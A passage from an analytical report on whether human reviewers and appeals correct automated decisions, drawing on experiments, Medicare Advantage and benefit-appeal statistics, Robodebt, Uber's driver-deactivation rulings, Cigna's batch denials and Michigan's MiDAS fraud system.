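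Some may have followed the generic AI because they expected it to pick better performers. It did fit the data more closely, classifying about 92% of applicants correctly compared with about 85% for the fair AI, although the researchers didn't test either on a separate set of applicants. In interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An employee who reviews our loan applicant's refusal might do the same. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

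A better interface might also help reviewers. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 people with no expertise in parole decide parole cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Participants' decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone. However, the researchers had balanced the recommendations, and adding the chart made decisions only marginally fairer than the recommendations alone did. They also generated the bias figures at random, so the chart may have made people more careful but couldn't have helped them tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

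### Reviewers who know more than the program

People at work often have more information than participants in an experiment. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied workers who use a risk score to screen calls to a child welfare hotline. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They had details of the call and could judge whether the score made sense, though they didn't know it was wrong.

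In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models on slightly different past data to predict each applicant's chance of admission from the same information. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the admissions officers, who also had a lot to read besides the score.

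Lee and colleagues found little sign that officers followed the score, even when the two models disagreed substantially. If officers had followed it, applicants placed in the eighth decile by one model and the fifth by the other would have been admitted more often when officers saw the higher score.

It's reassuring that an arbitrary choice between two models didn't decide who got a place. But the experiment doesn't show that officers corrected errors, since there was no right answer to compare their decisions with. They may have weighed the score sensibly or hardly looked at it. The university had introduced the score as a rough guide, such as for choosing which applications to read first, and never rejected anyone on the score alone. Its officers were in a very different position from a benefits officer who is asked to approve a refusal already on her screen.

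Professionals who override an algorithm don't always make decisions fairer. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Albright of a Kentucky bail reform that gave judges a recommended default based on a risk score. Judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. A different pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions in a trial that randomly varied whether they saw it.

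### Reviews that helped and hurt borrowers

Xia and colleagues told people choosing between banks that a human's revision could also leave them worse off. This seems to have happened at LendingClub, an American platform for loans between individuals. An algorithm set the interest rate, and staff then verified some borrowers, some of whom the platform had picked at random. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) compared borrowers from 2007 to 2020 who had identical recorded credit profiles, and found that those verified by staff had higher interest rates.

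If people were selected for verification at random, the reviewers caused the increase. The comparison is weaker if staff also selected some people for reasons not in the records, because those people might have been riskier anyway.

The reviewers' changes also helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the algorithm's rate. Woo and colleagues conclude that reviewers noticed risks the algorithm had missed, so the higher rates partly corrected errors, though no borrower would have welcomed the correction. They suggest that reviewers may also have been overcautious. Suppose a reviewer expects missing a risky borrower to be twice as bad for her as overcharging a safe one. She should then raise the rate whenever she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the borrower is riskier than the algorithm predicted, so most of the people she charges extra could be safe.

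A field experiment with loan officers had a better result for borrowers. Tian Lu, who studies information systems at Arizona State University, describes it in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. Some officers could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. They didn't disagree with it much more often than the other officers, but they chose better when to disagree, typically doing so when the factors seemed to contradict each other. As a result, they rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more borrowers who later defaulted. But too much disagreement made decisions worse.

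The two studies differ in too many ways to show why one group of reviewers helped borrowers and the other charged them more. Reviewers may make better corrections when the lender shows them the reasons for a score, and they will probably set higher rates if it blames them for defaults but never for overcharging.

### Checking debt cases when nobody replies

Courts also review cases in which the person affected has said nothing. If a person is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a contest. Court staff are supposed to check first that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County.

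The court's attorneys spend an average of four minutes per case checking over a dozen requirements. A case file has about 55 pages, which leaves a little over four seconds per page. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that the creditor should have lost in 4% of the cases because of serious defects, should have won a smaller judgment in 10%, and should have had to fix errors before getting a judgment in 32%.

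They then built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and points to the passages in the file that support its answer. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest on requirements that involved searching many documents, where the assistant reduced errors by up to 62%.

The result is hard to apply to the court because the students had more time and resources than court staff. Staff with four minutes per case might gain more from the assistant, because they currently miss more. Or they might accept its answers without opening the cited passages, which would be another case of automation bias. Worledge and colleagues had the assistant cite the file because earlier research found that people rely less on wrong recommendations when they can check the evidence, whereas free-form explanations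 can increase overreliance.

Hiring more staff would be another solution. The researchers' assistants took 14.1 minutes per case. The court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year, so spending that long on each would take about 7,050 hours instead of 2,000. The difference is roughly the working time of three full-time attorneys.

Even a perfect check of the papers would miss some wrongful judgments. It can catch a debt that is too old to sue over, but if the creditor has sued the wrong person, the file may look in order. The court needs to hear from the defendant to learn that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name.

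### Putting the decision subject into the experiment

These studies measure error correction and deference to a machine, but not outcome influence. The Greek teachers couldn't ask a pupil about an answer, and the job and loan applicants in the Joint Research Centre's study never addressed the people who chose between them. University applicants wrote essays, but Lee and colleagues varied the score, not the essays.

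The same gap appears in research methods. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and set out a framework for designing better ones. In the framework, a decision-maker, sometimes with an algorithm's advice, makes a decision about a "decision-recipient", and researchers then measure the recipient's outcome. The recipient does nothing that could affect the decision.

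In practice, people affected by a decision often talk to someone. According to HIIG, a German research institute that studied bank lending, front-desk staff advise loan applicants, help them avoid mistakes on the form and can forward an application to a risk analyst. Our loan applicant might be able to explain the mix-up with his namesake at the front desk before any analyst sees his file. An experiment that gives the analyst only a score and a profile leaves out such conversations.

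Researchers could measure outcome influence by giving reviewers the same file and refusal and randomly varying what the claimant sends: no letter, a letter without evidence, or a letter with receipts. Half the refusals would be wrong and half right. Suppose reviewers reversed 30% of the wrong refusals without a letter and 70% with receipts. The submission would account for 40 of those 70 percentage points, and the other 30 would be errors that reviewers could find without the claimant's help. If a moving letter without evidence also raised reversals of correct refusals from 5% to 15%, claimants would have influence that makes decisions less accurate.

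Researchers could adapt the reliance formula to measure influence on decisions about amounts. If a claimant says her income was $1,800, and reviewers put it at $2,100 on average from the file alone and at $1,860 after reading her letter, they have moved $240 of the $300 towards her figure, so her influence is 0.8. Researchers could compare this with how far the same reviewers move towards the program's figure.

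Such an experiment would have to last a while, because a reviewer who reads her first letter carefully may skim her five-hundredth. Only 51 of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using an algorithm.

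## Records of what happens when people ask for a review

Public agencies, insurers and online platforms count how many of their decisions people challenge and how many challenges succeed. The people in these records sent real evidence to reviewers and had something to lose, unlike most participants in the experiments. But the records rarely show what would have happened without that evidence, so they can't measure outcome influence directly.

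### How many refusals a review reverses

To find the share of all refusals that reviews reverse, we multiply the overturn rate by the appeal rate, which is the share of refusals that someone challenges:

share of refusals reversed = appeal rate × overturn rate

Medicare Advantage is a good test case because its insurers have reported the necessary figures for years. It offers private health plans that older and disabled Americans can choose instead of the government's traditional Medicare. Nearly all members need prior authorisation for some care, which means the insurer must approve it in advance.

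In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they appealed. Appeals therefore at least partly reversed about 380,000 denials, or roughly 9% of the total, while about 3.6 million denials went unappealed.

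Few denials were reversed because few were appealed. Even if insurers had granted every appeal, they would have reversed only 11.5% of their denials. With twice as many appeals and the same success rate, they would have reversed almost 19%.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. This newer figure can't be used for this calculation because the new reporting rules don't require insurers to publish how many appeals they received. It also covers only non-urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% to 67% may come from counting different cases.

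Many of these denials were not automated. Insurers' clinical staff review requests to decide whether care is medically necessary, according to *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog. Insurers also use AI to review requests, but they report one total for all denials, so we can't compare appeals against a program's decisions with appeals against a nurse's or doctor's.

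The totals also hide large differences between types of care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the inspector general's figures for patients who needed further care after a hospital stay. The last column below multiplies the two before it:

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
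|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Patients refused a nursing facility were half as likely to appeal as those refused a long-term care hospital, even though they almost always won when they did. As a result, reviews reversed a fairly similar share of all denials in all three rows, although the overturn rates among appeals differ by up to 59 percentage points. Overturn rates alone are therefore a very poor measure of how much the reviews changed.

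### Mistakes that nobody appealed

In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, the HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the 95% overturn rate for nursing facilities "raises concerns about denials that were not appealed". That is reasonable, but the rate covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't show that 95% of all denials were wrong. A 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth went too far in a similar way when it alleged that an algorithm for predicting how long patients need care had a 90% error rate, based on how often patients won their appeals.

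People choose which denials to appeal, and a doctor is more likely to spend an afternoon on a case she expects to win. The denials that nobody appealed could therefore contain far fewer mistakes than the appealed ones. We can learn almost nothing about the unappealed denials from the 2024 figures alone. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every other denial was right, about 9% of denials were wrong. That share rises to about 98% if all the unappealed denials were wrong too.

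To find out, someone has to check denials whether or not people appealed them. The inspector general's 2022 report did this with a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from 15 of the largest insurers during one week in June 2019, though some turned out to be ineligible for the review. Medical coding experts read the files, and doctors examined the records when the question was whether the patient needed the care. They estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

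We can combine this with KFF's finding that people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019. Out of 1,000 denials, 130 would have been of requests that met the rules, and people would have appealed 75. The 925 unappealed denials would then include between 55 mistakes (6%), if all 75 appeals were about requests that met the rules, and 130 (14%), if none were. By comparison, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that people did appeal.

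The range is rough. The audit's sample was small and covered only large insurers, whereas the appeal rate covers all of them. The inspector general also couldn't tell whether some of the 13% broke the rules, because it was unclear how far insurers could add their own medical criteria. An insurer may also reverse a denial after receiving a document that was missing from the original file, and an auditor might not count that denial as a mistake. Still, the audit is strong evidence that the overturn rate is much higher than the error rate among unappealed denials.

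If the 6% to 14% range applied in 2024, roughly 200,000 to 500,000 of the 3.6 million unappealed denials would have been for care that the rules covered.

### Who does not appeal

If people appealed only when they had a good case, a low appeal rate would be less worrying. Figures for traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for only a few services, suggest otherwise. KFF reports these results for the 2022 fiscal year:

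| Service | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Regular non-emergency ambulance trips | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

People appealed least often about equipment, where they were most likely to win. A company that drives the same patient to treatment several times a week loses regular income when Medicare refuses to pay, so it has a reason to appeal even a doubtful case. Equipment can be cheap enough that an appeal isn't worth the trouble. In one case in the Medicare Advantage audit, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. The doctors on the audit thought the walker was necessary, but a patient refused one might buy it or go without.

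Appeal rates also vary by insurer. In Medicare Advantage, they ranged from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser Foundation Health Plan to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may settle disagreements before they become appeals. Kaiser overturned 51% of appealed denials, so appeals reversed less than 1% of all its denials.

Insurers report totals for each contract, without details about the patients, so the figures can't show whether richer or better-educated patients appeal more, as Huq suspects, or whether the patients who give up are sicker. The inspector general found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from nursing home residents and 11% of those from everyone else. It would be useful to know whether these residents, who are often frail, appeal less than other patients.

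### Why insurers reverse their own denials

KFF suggests that the overturn rate may be high because insurers were wrong to refuse the original requests, or because the requests lacked documents that doctors supplied later. If the refusal was wrong, the appeal corrects an error that a reviewer could have found in the file. If a document was missing, the doctor changes the result by supplying it, so the patient has influence through the doctor.

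Some of the audited cases are clearly of the first kind. One insurer refused a follow-up MRI scan, saying the patient's lesion was too small to need one within a year. The original request already showed that the patient needed the scan to check for cancer, and the insurer approved it on appeal. Another insurer refused Botox for a bladder condition because it wanted records of earlier treatment, which it already had. It reversed that denial only after the inspector general asked for the file.

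KFF suggests that an insurer may also have a strategic reason to reverse its denial on appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the insurer's official star rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to deny requests freely and then approve those that are appealed.

This would fit the results in other insurance programmes. In 2025, the largest insurers overturned 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. Neither programme automatically sends upheld denials to an outside reviewer. The inspector general has suggested, more charitably to the insurers, that the difference arises because the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers check their denials more carefully.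 The programmes also have different patients and services, so the comparison can't show what causes the difference.

The insurer's motive matters for outcome influence. If it reverses a denial only to avoid the independent reviewer, a blank appeal form might work as well as a detailed letter. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* (Becker's Payer Issues) reports that UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials. When nearly everyone who appeals wins, the decision to appeal matters a great deal, but what the patient or doctor writes may hardly matter, because a good argument can't do much better than a bad one.

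A successful review can also come too late to undo the harm. A denial delayed patients' post-hospital care by five to six days on average, and many had to pay part of the cost of their extra days in hospital.

### Internal reconsideration and independent hearings

American benefit claimants, like British ones, usually have to ask the agency to reconsider before they can reach a judge. The independent stage has a much higher success rate in both countries:

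| Benefit | Internal reconsideration | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Independence Payment (PIP), England and Wales | 28% changed the award | 67% succeeded |
| US Social Security disability benefits | Roughly 15% succeeded | Around half succeeded |

The PIP reconsideration figure covers the five years to April 2026 and comes from the Department for Work and Pensions' official statistics. The hearing figure covers April to June 2026 and comes from *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), which includes all of Great Britain. The American figures are approximate and reflect the Social Security Administration's results in the early 2020s.

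Part of the gap is probably due to how the reviews work. In a mandatory reconsideration of a PIP decision, officials rely on the original assessment, according to the Scottish Commission on Social Security's *Literature Review*. If the assessor wrote that a claimant could walk 200 metres when she can manage only 20, the official may repeat the mistake. A tribunal can ask the claimant how far she walked that morning and what happened afterwards. American reconsideration is also done mainly on paper, by a different examiner, whereas the judge at the next stage usually questions the claimant.

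But the people who go on to a hearing are different too. They have already been refused at least twice, still think it worth continuing, and have had months to find an adviser and collect medical evidence. Their health may also have become worse. In the United States, a judge can consider their condition up to the date of the hearing, and can therefore award benefits to someone the agency was right to refuse a year earlier. Worsening health doesn't work as an explanation for PIP, because a British tribunal has to consider the claimant's circumstances at the time of the original decision.

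In Britain, reconsideration is a weaker form of review than appeal and succeeds less often, but it may well change more PIP awards because far more people go through it. Of every 100 people who ask for a reconsideration of a PIP decision, about 28 get a changed award. The department's statistics show that 34% of completed reconsiderations of first decisions lead to an appeal, and that the department concedes 19% of those appeals before the hearing, which would be 6 or 7 of the 34. If the tribunal heard all the others and 67% succeeded, another 18 people would get a better award. Appeals would then help about 25 people, slightly fewer than reconsideration. The figures cover somewhat different periods and groups, and some of the changes at reconsideration may have been small or even reductions.

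In the same figures, about 66 of the 100 people don't appeal. At most 28 of them have had their award changed, so at least 38 stop without any change. Perhaps most of them have a weak case. Others may have been put off by the wait, which averaged 37 weeks for benefit appeals that the tribunal closed in the spring of 2026, or by the risk of losing what they already have. The Scottish Commission on Social Security points out that a reconsideration can reopen the whole award and lower it. A claimant with a small award might sensibly decide not to challenge it.

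Tribunal hearings overturned 3% of all first PIP decisions from 2021 to 2025. This figure doesn't measure the share of decisions that were wrong, for the same reason that the 67% figure doesn't. The total also includes decisions that gave people what they asked for, leaving them nothing to appeal.

The department's concessions resemble the insurers' reversals. It conceded 19% of appeals against first decisions, but 45% of appeals against decisions made when it reviewed an existing award. The claimant may have sent new evidence with the appeal, or an official may have looked at the file properly for the first time and realised the department would lose. The tribunal's success rate excludes these claimants, even though they appealed and won.

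Success rates also vary by benefit. In the same quarter, claimants won 60% of all social security appeals cleared at a hearing, but only 45% of those about universal credit. PIP decisions depend on how a condition affects someone's daily life, which the claimant can describe first-hand. Universal credit decisions more often depend on income, savings or who lives in the household, where the claimant's own account may count for less. The tribunal's statisticians also recently began to count appeals withdrawn or struck out on the day of the hearing as cleared at a hearing, which probably lowers the reported success rates a little.

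A higher success rate doesn't prove that independent reviewers are more accurate. In 2017, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated that a typical disability claimant's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge. If two judges would decide the same claim differently, at least one is wrong, unless the law allows both answers. The office also found that claimants with a representative succeeded almost three times as often as those without one. But representatives are usually paid only if the claimant wins, which gives them reason to turn down weak cases, so the audit can't show how much their work improved claimants' chances.

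### Oral and paper hearings

Some tribunals let claimants choose between attending a hearing and having the case decided on paper. In British social security tribunals, claimants who attend have long won more often than those who don't. If attending causes the difference, claimants are changing the results by what they say, and the difference would be some of the best evidence in any official record that people can influence the outcome of their own cases.

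Claimants choose between oral and paper hearings, so a difference in win rates may reflect the strength of their cases. Suppose that 80% of claimants with strong cases win and 20% of those with weak cases do, whichever type of hearing they have. Then 65% of people at oral hearings will win if three quarters of them have strong cases, and 35% of people at paper hearings will win if only a quarter of them do. The win rate would be 30 points higher at oral hearings even if nothing claimants said there changed a decision.

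Strong cases may well end up at oral hearings, because advisers tend to recommend attending and people who have lost hope are less likely to take a day off to face a panel. But a claimant with conclusive medical records might see no reason to attend, and one with serious agoraphobia might be unable to.

Law Centre NI (2026) has published Northern Ireland's benefit appeal outcomes for the year to March 2026, broken down by whether the hearing was oral or on paper, whether it was remote or in person, and whether the claimant had a representative. Comparing oral and paper hearings among claimants with the same benefit and the same kind of representation would remove some of the selection bias, but not the part that comes from differences in the strength of their cases. Some of the smaller benefits also have too few cases to learn much from.

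The reasons British officials record for lost appeals are more direct evidence. In the figures the Department for Work and Pensions gave Parliament in the late 2010s, "cogent oral evidence" was the most common recorded reason why tribunals overturned PIP decisions. An official chose that reason from a list after the department had lost, and citing new evidence is more comfortable than admitting that the original decision was careless. But it is hard to believe that what claimants said made no difference in so many cases, especially when the panel has to decide whether someone can cook a meal or wash without help.

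Hearings probably matter less when a document can prove the point. The woman whose petrol money the program counted as income could win by sending a receipt, if she knew that the reimbursement was the problem. An oral hearing would help her most if she didn't know, because a panel member who asked about her wages might discover the error.

A tribunal could measure the effect of oral hearings without denying one to anybody. It could phone a random half of the claimants who had chosen a paper hearing, explain what happens at an oral one and offer to arrange it. If that half attended more oral hearings and won more cases than the other half, this would show that attending had helped. The tribunal would need to phone a lot of people, because many would still say no.

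### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to challenge decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on each complaint, which can't be made solely by automation. Users who ask for a review are therefore formally guaranteed human involvement, and the process involves far more decisions than any tribunal handles.

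The European Commission reported early in 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions since 2024 and that platforms had reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million. Platforms have recorded many billions of decisions in the Commission's public database, so users challenged only a small percentage at most. Most of the posts and adverts involved matter much less than a pension or a hospital bed, so people may reasonably not bother to ask for a review.

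The number of complaints also makes extensive human review seem unlikely. If a person spent one minute on each of the 165 million complaints, the work would take 2.75 million hours. The largest companies in the world could manage that, but a minute is not long to read a post in context and consider the user's explanation. The law requires supervision by qualified staff, which could mean that a program handles most complaints while employees check a sample.

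Users who are still unhappy can go to an out-of-court body certified by a national regulator. They pay little or nothing, and the platform normally covers the fee. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed about 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in just over half of those they closed. As in the benefit systems, outside review overturned a larger share of decisions than the platforms' own review, which overturned 30%, but far fewer people used it.

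Appeals Centre Europe, a body based in Dublin, reported in 2025 that it had ruled against platforms in more than three quarters of about 1,500 decisions. That figure includes cases it decided for the user by default because the platform didn't send the disputed content. Nobody at the body had seen the post in those cases, so the user hadn't persuaded anyone that it was acceptable. The decisions are also not binding, so a platform can refuse to restore a post even after the user wins.

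### Winning under Robodebt

The Australian government kept using Robodebt, its 2015 to 2019 scheme for matching benefit payments with tax records, even as recipients won individual reviews. The tax records usually covered a whole year, but benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, so the scheme spread annual income evenly across the year unless the person supplied better information.

Suppose a man was unemployed and on benefits for 13 fortnights, then found a job and earned $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. He correctly reported no income while he was on benefits. His tax record shows $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The program would calculate that he had $1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits and raise a debt against him.

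Some recipients took such debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In several decisions from March 2017 onwards, tribunal member Terry Carney found that averaging could not establish a debt, because an average doesn't show what someone earned in any particular fortnight and the department had to prove that the person owed money. His reasoning covered every debt that rested on averaging alone, but the department applied each decision only to the case in question.

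The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that when the tribunal's first tier rejected the scheme's method, the department neither changed the scheme nor appealed. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions. First-tier decisions on social security were private, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily find out that the tribunal had rejected the method.

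The department had little financial reason to appeal a first-tier loss, which cost it one debt, because losing a public appeal could cost it all of them. Under the earlier formula, if 1% of recipients went to the tribunal and all of them won, the overturn rate would be 100%, but 99% of the unlawful debts would remain.

Court challenges had a similar problem at first. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, and her case ended without a ruling on the method. Deanna Amato brought a second case, and the government conceded in November 2019 that averaging alone had not been a lawful basis for her debt. It stopped relying on averaging that month and later settled a class action. The judge who approved the settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

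Masterton and the people who won at the tribunal had real influence over their own cases. Each time, the department could give one person what they wanted and carry on as before. Similarly, an insurer can approve one patient's nursing care to avoid an outside review.

The Royal Commission recommended that the government identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and publish first-tier social security decisions with the names removed. Publication would let later recipients cite decisions like Carney's and let benefits advisers see that the same method had failed in several cases. The Commission also recommended bringing back the Administrative Review Council, a body that advised on the review system and had stopped operating years earlier.

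## Case evidence on staff who confirm automated decisions

When employees routinely confirm automated decisions, the people affected don't have to ask for a review, as tribunal claimants and Medicare patients did, and the organisation can say that a person made the decision. Court rulings, official reviews, leaked documents and interviews show how some of these employees worked. Some had a second or two for each case or never heard from the person affected, while others noticed that the program was wrong and did not follow it.

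### What Uber could prove about its reviewers

Uber used software with dozens of rules to look for fraud by its drivers, and two employees on its risk team made the final decision to close an account. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati.

Four Uber drivers argued in court in Amsterdam that the decisions to close their accounts were solely automated. The first court disagreed in 2021 because two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, as WageIndicator's *March 2021* explains. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the decisions were solely automated for three of the four drivers.

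Uber told the appeal court that employees had investigated each case manually, but it couldn't show that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". It had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release by the campaign group that brought the cases. The employees worked in Krakow, and the court saw no evidence that they had contacted the three drivers. The court also had no examples or figures for drivers whose accounts Uber had blocked temporarily until it spoke to them and made a decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

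The ruling is therefore about what Uber could prove. Its employees may have investigated carefully but kept poor records. Still, it seems right to make the company prove its case, since it holds the evidence. Uber's privacy notice probably also weakened its case, because it said the company used automated decision-making to deactivate users for fraud.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before closing the account. The court thought this made real human intervention plausible. We don't know whether anything the driver said could have changed the decision, but the interview gave Uber a defence it lacked against the other three drivers.

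The driver also lost the right to an explanation, because the court held that people are entitled to information about the logic of a decision only if the decision was solely automated. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

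The three successful drivers were entitled to know which factors Uber had considered and roughly how it had weighted them. The court accepted that Uber could protect some trade secrets, but not by withholding everything. The case was about the drivers' data rights, although Worker Info Exchange calls them innocent. Winning it gave them material they could use to contest the accusation of fraud.

On the same day, the court ruled on a request by three drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola had to explain how it used "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles, and how it allocated rides. According to the drivers' union ADCU, in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber*, an earlier ruling had classified Ola's deductions from drivers' pay as automated decisions. The Ola dispute was mainly about access to information, so it provides little evidence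 about what Ola's staff did.

In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the April ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings.

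Uber said it would appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The fine and the court's ruling concern different decisions, so the fine doesn't simply confirm the ruling. The court dealt with permanent removals for fraud, in which employees at least formally took part.

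### A second or two per case

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx. The program checked each claim against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. It marked claims that didn't match for denial, and a company doctor signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

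At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If the doctors had spent two minutes on each claim, they would have needed 10,000 hours. Former employees said the doctors signed without opening the patients' records, which would fit that speed.

Cigna replied that the reports were misleading. It said it used the process only for routine, inexpensive tests that patients had already received, so nobody went without care. A surprise bill usually does less harm than a missed operation. Letting a program apply a simple list might also be reasonable, but then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and a patient who needed a test for an unusual reason has to appeal before anyone learns the reason. When Cigna added one such test to the system, it had estimated in an internal document that about 5% of people would appeal.

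Patients in California filed a proposed class action in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. Judges at this stage ask whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it had happened, so the ruling did not establish how the doctors had worked.

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for otherwise automated systems in which a human acts as a rubber stamp. One example is Facebook, where content moderators, many of them badly paid contractors, had a few seconds to decide whether to remove a post. An algorithm helped choose which complaints reached them, partly by counting how many users had complained, and another checked their answers for consistency. Wagner suspects that Facebook employed the moderators partly to give the impression that people were in control. He relies on press reports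 and research from before 2019, so his description may not match the company's current practice.

Wagner also discusses border police who use an algorithm to pick out airline passengers for a search. The algorithm combines airline booking records with other data, such as social media data bought from private companies, to estimate how likely each passenger is to be a criminal. He cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, but this figure is for ordinary passport checks. Wagner infers that guards would have little more time to assess an algorithm's output, which is plausible but hasn't been measured here.

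### Fraud findings with and without staff

The best-known comparison of decisions with and without human involvement comes from Michigan. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire and could treat failure to reply within ten days as grounds for finding fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. The agency could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount, and collect both from wages and tax refunds.

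The agency stopped letting the program make these findings alone in 2015. It later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period and reported these results:

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 automated findings put the error rate at 93%. The error rate was much lower in cases where staff were involved, but nearly 10,000 people in those cases were still wrongly accused.

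The 44% may understate how well staff caught errors, because it is the share of mistakes among people whom the agency found guilty of fraud and leaves out anyone whom staff cleared. Suppose the program flagged 100 people, 85 of them wrongly, and staff confirmed all 15 correct accusations and 12 of the wrong ones. The error rate among the 27 findings would be 44%, even though staff had cleared 73 of the 85 people who were wrongly accused.

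The comparison gives some support to the idea that staff prevented mistakes, but we can't conclude that they did, or estimate how many, because we don't know how many people the staff cleared or how the agency divided the cases. Staff may have received the cases in which the claimant had replied, and those could have been easier to get right. "Some staff involvement" could also mean anything from a phone call to a click.

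If replies made the difference, claimants had influence when they could supply information, and the program's worst errors came from treating people who didn't reply as guilty. Checking the file more carefully would have helped only if the file contained evidence against the accusation. Phoning a claimant who no longer used her online account might have helped more.

Compensation came slowly. The state refunded about $21 million after its review, but people who had gone bankrupt or lost wages also wanted damages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to sue the state, which then agreed to a $20 million settlement.

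### Staff who are allowed to disagree but don't

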